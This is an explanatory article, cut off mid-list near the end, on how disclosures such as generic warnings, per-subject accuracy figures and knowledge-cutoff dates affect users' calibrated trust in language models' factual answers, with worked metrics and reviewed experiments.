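# Which disclosures help users judge when to trust an AI model's factual claims

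## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that developers train on a large amount of text, first to predict the next word and then to answer questions and follow instructions. People ask these models questions they used to answer with a search engine or a reference book, such as the date of a treaty, the population of a town or the usual dose of a drug. Many of the model's answers are right, but some are wrong, and users who do not already know the answer have to decide whether to accept, check or reject what the model tells them.

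Disclosure is information about a model's reliability that its developer, or a company that builds products on the model, gives to users. These companies may place a warning under the chat box that the model can make mistakes, state the date when its training data end, or publish accuracy scores from tests, occasionally by subject. They may also provide a confidence level or links to sources with an answer, or publish a record of errors and corrections. Disclosure can make users more or less wary of a model without making them any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Explaining how this happens requires a few definitions, most of which come from research on automation and forecasting.

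### Why a false answer sounds like a true one

The tone of a model's answer rarely shows that it is false, and the reasons lie in how developers build and test models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes two pressures behind this. The first acts while the model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns and the capitals of countries appear often, so a model learns both. Birthdays follow no pattern, and an obscure person's birthday may appear once or never. For a simplified setting, the paper proves that a model's error rate on such facts just after this training is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, the model should give false birthdays at least about a fifth of the time, even if the text contains no errors. The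 model has learned how sentences about birthdays are worded, so it can write one without having learned the date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) illustrate an earlier version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because he was born in the autumn.

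Tests also encourage models to guess. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong one or an "I don't know", so a guess never scores worse than an admission of ignorance, and developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that the people whose ratings steer the later stages of training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Guessing is hard to reduce by instruction alone. When Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 a scoring rule equivalent to losing three or nine points for each error, all four guessed so often that they would have scored better by never answering.

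*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as fact. Users therefore need evidence other than the wording to tell the two apart.

### Trust and reliance

The standard account of trust in machines long predates chatbots. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on autopilots, plant controllers and similar systems, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, which shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because switching it on is more trouble than it is worth.

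For factual claims, it is more useful to define trust narrowly, as a user's belief about how likely a claim is to be true, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Lee and See would place this belief one step before trust, which they treat as an attitude, but an attitude can't be compared with how often a model's claims are true. Reliance is whether the user then accepts, checks or rejects the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that trust and reliance are not linearly related, since people also rely on a model to save time or reduce their workload.

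In ordinary speech, people often don't distinguish trust from reliance. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT. One respondent reported trusting its information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, and at 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. But the chance that an answer is right does not depend on what the reader plans to do with it (unless important questions are also harder). The respondent probably wanted more certainty before acting when the answer had to be correct, which is a difference in reliance, not trust.

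A user's trust in a model is calibrated when it matches how often the model's claims are true. Lee and See distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust follows real differences in what the machine can do. For individual answers, the corresponding measure is discrimination, which is how well a user's trust separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A user can have perfect calibration and no discrimination.

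### One hundred answers

Suppose a user asks a model 100 questions, 50 about geography and 50 about drug doses. The model answers 48 of the geography questions and 32 of the dose questions correctly, for a total of 80. The user cannot see these results, but the model has worked well for her in the past, so she is 90% confident in each answer.

Write $p_i$ for her belief in answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To measure calibration, sort the $N$ answers into bins by how strongly she believes them, and in each bin $B_m$ compare her average belief with the share of answers that are right. The expected calibration error, in the form that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

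$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{belief}(B_m) - \text{accuracy}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All her answers sit in one bin, where she believes 90% and the model achieves 80%, so her calibration error is 0.10.

Now she reads a warning that the model makes mistakes, and by luck it lowers her confidence in every claim to exactly 80%. Her calibration error drops to zero, but she believes a claim about a drug dose as firmly as one about a capital city. She is 16 points too doubtful about geography and 16 points too trusting about doses, and these errors cancel because both kinds of claim fall in the same confidence bin. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models. A model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but cannot discriminate between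 its right and wrong answers.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the average squared distance between belief and truth:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a user's belief that an answer is right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, a user who is 90% confident in every answer scores 0.170, because each right answer contributes 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81. A user who is 80% confident in every answer scores 0.160, because the contributions are 0.04 and 0.64.

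Suppose that instead of the warning she gets accuracy figures by subject, and adopts them: 96% for geography, 64% for doses. Her calibration error is again zero, so that measure cannot tell the subject figures from the warning. The Brier score can, because it falls to 0.134. Some algebra shows where the gain comes from. Group the answers by how strongly she believes them, write $a$ for the model's overall accuracy, and the score splits exactly into three terms:

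$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{overall accuracy}} + \underbrace{\text{mean}(\text{belief} - \text{accuracy})^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\text{mean}(\text{accuracy} - a)^2}_{\text{separation}}$$

The means are weighted by group size. With $a$ at 0.8, the term that depends only on overall accuracy is 0.16, whatever the user believes. Believing every claim with 90% confidence adds 0.01 of miscalibration, which the warning removes. The subject figures also remove it, and they subtract a further 0.0256 because each subject's accuracy differs from the average by 0.16.

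To measure discrimination by itself, researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a right answer, picked at random, has a higher belief than a wrong answer picked at random, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

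The formula printed by Steyvers and colleagues gives no credit for ties. Without half credit for ties, a user who believed every answer equally would score 0, even though she does as well as a coin flip. In the example there are 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. A user with one belief for every answer ties on all of them and scores 0.5, whether that belief is 90% or 80%. With the subject figures, a right geography answer outranks a wrong dose in 48 × 18 = 864 pairs, 672 pairs tie, and a wrong geography answer outranks a right dose in the other 64. The score is 864 plus half of 672, or 1,200 out of 1,600, which is an AUC of 0.75.

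In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who read the models' ordinary explanations reached an AUC of about 0.6 and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

### When to check

Better beliefs are worth something to the user only through what she does. Let $L$ be the loss she suffers if she acts on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of checking one. Accepting a claim she believes at $p$ carries an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. If a check always catches an error, she should check whenever

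$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

which is to say, whenever her belief is below $1 - c/L$. Forecasters use the same reasoning to decide when a chance of rain justifies moving the picnic. With a loss of 4 and a cost of 1, the threshold is 75%.

| What the user believes | Calibration error | Brier score | AUC | What she does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.10 | 0.170 | 0.50 | accepts everything | 80 |
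| 80% for every answer, after a warning | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 | accepts everything | 80 |
| 96% for geography, 64% for doses | 0 | 0.134 | 0.75 | accepts geography, checks doses | 58 |

A disclosure helps only if it changes what someone does. Before the warning, the user accepts all 100 answers and loses 4 for each of the 20 errors, or 80 in total. The warning makes her beliefs more accurate, but she still accepts every answer and loses the same 80. The accuracy figures by subject put the drug-dose answers below her threshold for accepting them unchecked, so she checks them. Her total loss falls to 58, with 50 from checking and 8 from the two geography errors she still accepts.

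A sterner warning can also leave her worse off. If it lowered her confidence in every claim to 70%, she would check them all, for a loss of 100, compared with 80 if she had ignored the warning.

Warnings can still be useful, because stakes vary. Suppose an error is between five and ten times as bad as having to check a claim. A user who gives every claim a 90% chance of being true will accept them all, while a user who gives every claim an 80% chance will check them all and have a smaller average loss. The 0.01 that the warning takes off the Brier score measures this benefit. If the ratio $c/L$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across many users, a fall in the Brier score equals twice the fall in their average loss, as a fraction of $L$. The warning lowers losses only for users whose ratio is between 0.1 and 0.2, so it doesn't help the user in the earlier example, whose ratio is 0.25.

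In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive a more general rule for a person who either accepts a machine's recommendation or works out the answer herself and gets it right with probability $a_h$. In the present notation, she should accept when $p \geq a_h - c/L$. If more than about one in nine of her own checks are wrong, the threshold falls below 64%, the drug doses are no longer worth checking, and the subject figures give her no benefit. The rule assumes a rational user who takes the stated confidence at face value, so it gives the most a disclosure could achieve, and real users may benefit less.

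### Overreliance and underreliance

Experiments can also skip beliefs and count actions. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. As rates:

$$\text{overreliance} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{underreliance} = \frac{\text{right answers rejected}}{\text{all right answers}}$$

The user's overreliance is 100% both before and after the warning, but falls to 10% with the subject figures. Her underreliance stays at zero as long as she checks the doses. If she rejected all the doses without checking them, she would lose 32 of the 80 right answers, an underreliance of 40%.

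Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that such counts depend on how a decision turned out. The two wrong geography answers count as overreliance, although accepting a claim at 96% was the right decision at those stakes. They propose splitting a person's loss into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few answers overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. In their setting, a person chooses between her own answer and the machine's, but the same split applies when a user decides whether to check an answer. A user who checks 50 of the 100 answers at random has no reliance loss, because she checks as many as the user with the subject figures. She loses 50 to the checks and 40 to the ten errors she misses, for a total of 90, compared with 58 for the other user. The difference of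 32 is all discrimination loss, and she would have lost less by checking nothing.

Many experiments on AI advice have participants answer a question, see the advice, and answer again. *Knowing About Knowing*, an experiment of this type, uses two measures that count only the cases in which the person and the machine disagreed at first and one of them was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives them in a form equivalent to this:

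$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{switched to right advice}}{\text{began wrong, advice right}} \qquad \text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{kept own right answer}}{\text{began right, advice wrong}}$$

The design keeps chance agreement between a person and the AI from being counted as good judgment. It suits a doctor reading a scan with software better than it suits someone looking up a fact, who usually has no initial answer.

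### The levels at which disclosures work

Lee and See ask how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it applies to the whole machine or to a particular function, and whether it follows changes over time. Disclosures also differ in specificity, which limits what each one can do.

General warnings, overall accuracy scores and hallucination rates (how often a model guesses instead of abstaining on questions it fails to answer correctly) all describe the model as a whole. They move a user's belief in every claim in the same direction and, taken literally, by the same rule, so they cannot directly raise the AUC. A warning might raise it indirectly if it prompts the user to think for herself and remember that questions about doses are harder than questions about capitals.

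Accuracy figures by subject divide questions by topic, and a knowledge-cutoff date divides them by the age of the facts involved. The user can treat each group differently, but neither disclosure helps her tell right answers from wrong ones within a group. In the example, she has to check all 50 doses to find the 18 wrong ones.

Confidence and sources apply to a single answer, and their potential benefit is far greater. A perfect signal would let her check only the 20 wrong answers and lose 20 instead of 58. Actual signals fall well short. Yona and colleagues find that the confidence scores researchers extract from models mostly reach an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions, before anyone has tried to convey them to a user. They also note that hedging every answer gives no information about any particular answer.

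Some disclosures come after the user has decided whether to trust a claim. One example is a correction log, a public, dated record of known false claims, what the developer did about them and whether the fix worked. It may still come in time to undo the damage, and it can change what the user believes next time.

### Studies of trust and studies of discrimination

A common way to test a disclosure is to show it to only some participants and ask everyone how much they trust the model. If average trust is 90% without the disclosure and 80% with it, the experimenter still needs to know how often the model is right on the questions at issue to tell whether the disclosure brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the disclosure moved trust further from it.

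Even when the AI's accuracy is known, average trust doesn't show whether users' trust is calibrated. In the running example, the warning and the subject figures both produce an average trust of 80%, but the losses are 80 and 58 respectively. A user who had the subjects backwards, believing geography answers at 64% and dose answers at 96%, would also average 80%. She would check the 50 safe answers, accept the 50 risky ones, and lose 122, with an AUC of 0.25. The average would also be 80% if half the participants ignored the disclosure and believed everything at 100%, while the other half became alarmed and dropped to 60%. None of them would hold a calibrated belief, and their average Brier score would be 0.200, worse than the 0.170 of a group that believed everything at 90%.

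Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should, and concluded that trust ratings do not show this. They also criticise some behavioural measures. How often people agree with the advice, or switch to it, does not show whether the advice was right. The accuracy of final decisions, which 16 of the 22 experiments reported, rises whenever the model improves, even if people simply follow its advice. Thirteen of the experiments measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. This imbalance is a concern for research on warnings, because a warning that made people reject all advice would eliminate overreliance and seem successful if underreliance were not measured.

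A useful experiment needs both right and wrong answers, which the experimenter can tell apart, and a belief or decision from each participant about each answer. It also needs many of these judgments. Each participant in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues judged 40 answers, which was enough to compute an AUC for each person but too few for a calibration error, which they could estimate only for whole groups. Calibration is also hard to measure in models. MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. For a model that gets about 16% of them wrong, *The Verification Tax* (2026) estimates that the smallest calibration error an evaluator can reliably detect is about 0.028, nearly five times the corresponding figure for accuracy.

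The choice of questions also affects measured calibration. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that covered every level of model confidence, so the models answered only 50 to 63% of them correctly. A participant with a fair idea of how such models do on everyday questions would have looked overconfident. The selection would have lowered her AUC less, because overestimating every answer's chance of being correct by the same amount doesn't change how she ranks the answers.

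## General warnings that a model can be wrong

ChatGPT displays the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." below the box where users type, and Google's Gemini displays a similar one. Few disclosures take a developer less work, because the text is fixed and nobody has to test the model or examine the answer. The same warning appears whether the answer correctly names a capital city or invents a drug dose.

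Bayes' rule gives the amount by which such a line should change a reader's belief in the answer above it:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{warning})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{warning}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

A warning that appears under every answer is as likely to accompany a correct answer as a wrong one, so seeing it under a particular answer doesn't change the odds that the answer is correct. It may still teach a reader about the model as a whole. Someone who assumed that chatbots look up every fact may learn that they don't, and lower her estimate of the model's overall accuracy. She will then trust every answer less, but she will be no better at picking out the wrong ones unless the warning prompts her to think for herself.

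*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the interventions it covered. The review distinguishes whether a warning might change people's suspicion of an answer, their checking of it, or their reliance on it. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, and few measured suspicion or checking, so when a warning fails, it is often unclear which step failed.

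### The one-line warning

Two experiments compared the exact wording of ChatGPT's warning with no warning, and neither found a significant effect. In a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, 186 medical students each diagnosed three cases written to fit two diagnoses. They then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis, and could change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.46 to 2.59. Students also followed the advice so rarely that a warning could not have reduced the rate by much. Because both diagnoses fit every case, the trial could not show whether the warning helped students tell good advice from bad.

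In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a misleading, one-sided article arguing for trickle-down economics. Their first experiment divided 603 American adults into six groups, one of which saw ChatGPT's warning line after the article. That group's trust in AI-generated information did not differ significantly from that of people who read the article alone, and the article influenced their reasoning just as much. The evidence that the line had no effect on trust is weak, however, because the data were only about 1.6 times as likely under no effect as under some effect. Another group first read 174 words on why AI text can be biased or false. This lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, so people can evidently be persuaded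 by a source even when they trust it less. In a second experiment, correcting the article's claims did reduce its influence.

The best evidence for a uniform warning comes from *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed 419 people 18 questions with answers from ChatGPT, of which six were true, six contained a minor fabrication and six a major one. Half the participants saw the same warning of possible inaccuracy with every answer. They rated the fabricated answers as less accurate than the other participants did, while their ratings of the true answers did not fall significantly. So the warning slightly improved people's ability to tell true answers from fabricated ones, even though it carried no information about any particular answer.

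The improvement was small. Partial eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation a factor explains once the others are set aside, was 0.01 for the warning's different effect on true and false answers, compared with 0.59 for the difference between true and false answers themselves. The fabrications also contained clues that they were false. In one example, the true answer was "white". The minor fabrication changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the major one changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by the world's space agencies. Slowing down can help a reader catch such clues, but it won't expose a false birthday, because a wrong date looks like a right one.

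### Longer messages

Developers could replace the single-line warning with a fuller explanation of what can go wrong. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested this with 500 American adults and questions about health. A comparison group of 116 saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards that each described a risk, gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with the model's response. The cards came in four versions, covering either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how models work, for instance that they generate text by probability and cannot easily trace their sources. Everyone then clicked through the same five scripted conversations and answered questions about trust.

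On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who had read the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations (d = -0.45, 95% confidence interval -0.66 to -0.24). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = -0.26). Explaining how models work may have lowered it a little further, but that difference was not statistically significant (d = -0.21, p = 0.07). The comparison group saw the standard line, so these figures measure only what the cards add to it and don't estimate the line's own effect.

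The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a model for health information, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The participants' written comments may explain why. Many resolved to be careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

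These are averages, and the results varied with how much people knew about AI, which the researchers had measured with a two-question test. In the comparison group, the people who knew least trusted the models most and were also the most confident in deciding when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among these people, bringing it closer to that of participants who knew more. Confidence increased only among the more knowledgeable. For the others, losing some confidence may have been an improvement, because their earlier confidence had little basis. Confidence fell most among people who said they disliked analytical thinking, and they may simply have become confused.

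The effect of the cards also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using a model and using a search engine. The cards shifted their relative comfort towards search for medical questions (d = -0.29), where factual errors matter a great deal, and for help in living with an impairment or condition (d = -0.30). The shift was small and not significant for lifestyle advice and emotional companionship, and companionship was the only task for which people preferred the model whatever they had read.

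That is encouraging, but participants never judged which of the model's answers were right, so the experiment cannot show whether trust fell most where the model was least accurate. The trust scale was also broad. It covered whether the model was effective at providing health information, but also whether it cared about the user's well-being and whether people would share their name and address with it.

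### Warnings inside each answer

A warning can also appear in the answer itself, where it is harder to miss. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school admission test (the LSAT) and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be good or bad, and then answered again. One group saw the advice with a fixed reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A second group saw colour highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and a third saw reasoning that did not state the answer.

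The table counts only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer. Overreliance here means following advice that was no better than one's own answer, and underreliance means refusing advice that was better. For the jars, moving more than halfway towards the advice counts as following it. When people can only follow or refuse advice, the AUC is the average of the share of good advice they followed and the share of bad advice they refused. The last column shows the AUC calculated this way from the published rates.

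| Task | Form of advice | Overreliance | Underreliance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Advice alone | 56% | 34% | 0.55 |
| Logic | With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.64 |
| Logic | With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 0.57 |
| Logic | With the answer left out | 37% | 42% | 0.61 |
| Jars | Advice alone | 61% | 20% | 0.60 |
| Jars | With disclaimer | 53% | 26% | 0.61 |
| Jars | With uncertain words highlighted | 58% | 20% | 0.61 |
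| Jars | With the answer left out | 45% | 55% | 0.50 |

On the logic questions, the plain disclaimer did better than the more elaborate designs. Highlighting and leaving out the answer reduced overreliance further, but people who saw them also tended to refuse more of the good advice. The disclaimer reduced both overreliance and refusals of good advice. The ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), and no other intervention improved it significantly. The disclaimer also made people's confidence more sensible, in that those who followed bad advice gained less confidence from it than those who followed good advice.

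This result is tentative because neither the fall in overreliance nor the fall in underreliance was clearly significant by itself, and the researchers did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. On the jar task, the disclaimer mostly made people rely less on the advice, whether it was good or bad. Bo and colleagues also deliberately left out factual questions, because people cannot reason their way to the answers. Someone reminded to verify a logic answer can reread the passage, but checking a date requires an outside source, and the experiment asked participants not to consult any. Together with the neon-green answers, the logic result suggests that a general warning helps when looking at the answer again would be enough to reveal the error.

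An earlier classroom experiment, reported in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. In spring 2024, 199 students on a university database course used a tutor built on GPT-4. For about half of them, the tutor ended each response with a reminder to check its accuracy. The students answered a hard question, consulted the tutor and revised their answers. After revision, average scores out of 1 fell by 0.14 without the reminder and by 0.05 with it (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminder also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22, which may mean that they questioned it more closely. But the tutor's help on this question was mostly poor, so a student who ignored all of it would have done well, and the experiment could not have detected underreliance. In their comments afterwards, no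 student mentioned the reminder, though several asked for accuracy statistics, a confidence figure for each response, or citations.

### Showing people a limitation

A developer can also demonstrate a particular weakness. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 British adults and a program that classifies photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or harmless. Five groups received different introductions. The first group saw no example predictions, the second saw confident ones, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the program's prediction for the same lesion. Everyone then rated 15 predictions for trust, trustworthiness and likely accuracy.

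Only the demonstration of the limitation reliably affected calibration, and only in these case-by-case ratings, not in a general questionnaire about trust. Even in these ratings, the group that saw the limitation differed significantly from the group with no examples on only three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. Surprisingly, people who saw the limitation trusted the predictions more, at about 73% compared with 67%.

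Ventura and colleagues averaged each participant's 15 case-by-case ratings and compared the average with the program's overall performance. They did not use the ratings to test whether participants trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. A participant who trusted all the wrong predictions and doubted all the right ones could score as well as one who did the opposite.

Little of this applies to factual claims. The program performs one task, and it displayed a melanoma score and a reliability score with every photograph. Few chatbot answers come with such scores. Lay people can often look up a fact, but they cannot check a diagnosis from a photograph. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be to ask it for the same person's birthday three times and show the user the three different dates it gives, and we cannot tell from the experiment how people would react to that.

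In some settings, a warning might raise trust, because people may take frankness about a weakness as a sign of quality. In a survey reported in *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), one of 52 respondents wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

### When lowering all trust is useful

General warnings can still be useful. Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated the accuracy of language models, and when people trust nearly every answer too much, lowering their trust in all answers brings their average trust closer to the models' actual accuracy. The cards that Zhou and colleagues wrote lowered trust, most of all among people who knew little about AI and trusted it most. This helps a developer whose users accept almost every answer, even if those users still cannot tell which answers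 are wrong.

Whether a general warning helps, however, depends on who the users are. The medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study gave ChatGPT's advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments. The database students began the course assignment with an average trust in chatbots of 3.15 out of 7. A warning that further lowered the trust of users like these could lead them to reject more good answers.

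The size of the reduction is also hard to get right. A fall from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale cannot be compared with a model's accuracy, so it may have been too small or too large. A fixed warning stays the same even when the developer replaces the model with a more accurate one. Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in messages that identify where a system tends to fail, though they found only limited evidence for them.

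### Repetition and attention

People often stop responding to a signal they encounter repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. This seems likely to happen with a warning that appears under every answer. Several of these papers raise the possibility, but none tested it by varying how often people saw a warning over days or weeks. Bo and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis about their disclaimer. Zhou and colleagues, whose participants read the cards once, leave open how long the cards' effect lasts.

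Todkar reports signs of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring whatever sits in the usual place for notices. Participants rated how much a disclaimer had influenced them, and for texts about AI the average was 3.11 out of 5 with a banner at the top and 3.12 with no disclaimer. But the survey did not vary how often the disclaimer was repeated, and its position made no significant difference. Such ratings are also weak evidence about attention, because participants who saw no disclaimer still reported that one had moderately influenced them.

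Repeating a warning over a short period does not seem to remove its effect entirely. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues saw the same warning 18 times in a session that typically lasted about 16 minutes, and on average it still lowered their ratings of false answers. The effect of longer exposure is harder to study because most participants have already been exposed to such warnings. About 70% of the people in the experiment with logic questions and jars used chatbots at least once a month, so many had probably already seen a warning of this kind.

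## Knowledge-cutoff dates

A knowledge-cutoff date is the date when a model's training data end, according to its developer. It gives users a reason to doubt some answers more than others, which a general warning does not. For example, a user who reads that a model's knowledge stops in August 2025 can tell that she should look elsewhere for the result of an election held that November.

She may also conclude that the model knows about everything important that happened before August 2025, which is often false. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer's date, called the reported cutoff, from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model has learned. A model can have different effective cutoffs for different sources. The paper gives the example of a person who asks for tax advice from a model with a reported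 cutoff of 2023, when its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

### Why knowledge doesn't end on a single date

People keep writing about an event for years after it happens. A developer who collects web pages in July will find much more about the previous year than about June, so the model learns less about the last few months before the cutoff. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* that this is why models do worse on newer medical guidelines, which other articles have had less time to cite.

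New collections of web pages also contain many old pages. Most developers rely on Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically gathers pages from across the web. Cheng and colleagues found that a crawl from 2023 contains versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, some of them copies on other websites. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss pages that differ only in spacing or citation numbering. If eight copies of a town's Wikipedia article list the former mayor and two list the current one, a model trained on all ten will tend to name the former mayor.

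A model may also know about some events after its cutoff. Developers train models further on conversations and people's ratings of answers, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the reported date may leave out this later material. Developers can also add recent facts to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic reportedly used it to tell a Claude model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had become president in January 2025. The paper advises researchers who test whether models can predict events and need to be sure that a model hasn't already seen the outcome. For them, the only firm limit is the model's release date, and even that is unreliable if the developer later updates the system prompt. Ordinary users face more risk from a model's knowledge ending too early.

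### The dates developers publish

Anthropic has addressed part of this problem by publishing two dates. A footnote in its *Models overview*, a page for software developers, defines the "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The "training data cutoff" is later and covers all the data used. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025 and the training data cutoff was July 2025. If a user asks about April 2025, the model may have seen something about that month, but Anthropic doesn't suggest that users rely on it.

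The distinction between the reliable date and the training-data cutoff is easily lost. Koog's *Sonnet_4_5*, a reference page for a programming library, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's "knowledge cutoff" as July 2025 and does not mention January. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's page for ordinary users, also gives one date per model, but the kind of date varies. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it gives the training-data cutoff of July 2025, five months after the reliable date. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it gives August 2025, which the developer page lists as the reliable date, with training data running to January 2026. The page describes both dates the same way, saying the model "was trained on data up until" then. Anthropic's (2026) Transparency Hub, which summarises its models' tests and limits, gives the reliable date for Sonnet 4.6 as May 2025, so a careful user could find three different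 dates for that model.

Cutoff disclosures for newer models are no clearer. In a later version of the developer page, Anthropic gives a single date, June 2026, for each of four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and refers readers to the Transparency Hub for the two cutoffs behind it. But on 2 October 2026, the Hub's entries for those four models gave no cutoff date. Its entry for the slightly older Claude Opus 5 gave May 2026 as the reliable cutoff date. Anthropic released that model in July, so people had very little time before then to write about the most recent events it was supposed to cover.

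Other developers' practices also vary, at least for models released in 2025. OpenAI gave a cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5, according to *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), while the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek published no date for DeepSeek-V3.2. Google gave January 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Moonshot, another Chinese open-weight developer, gave July 2025 for Kimi K2. None of these dates is specific to a subject.

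### Finding the effective cutoff from dated documents

Cheng and colleagues worked out how to estimate an effective cutoff without seeing the training data. Their method relies on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. Text that closely resembles the training data gets higher probabilities. The usual summary is perplexity, which for a passage of $T$ tokens is

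$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

For Wikipedia, the method goes as follows:

1. Take about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and download the version of each that was current in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
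2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, discard the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results, which removes oddities such as an article that briefly became a redirect, and average the rest to get $\bar P(m)$.
4. Rescale the monthly averages so that the best month scores 0 and the worst scores 1:

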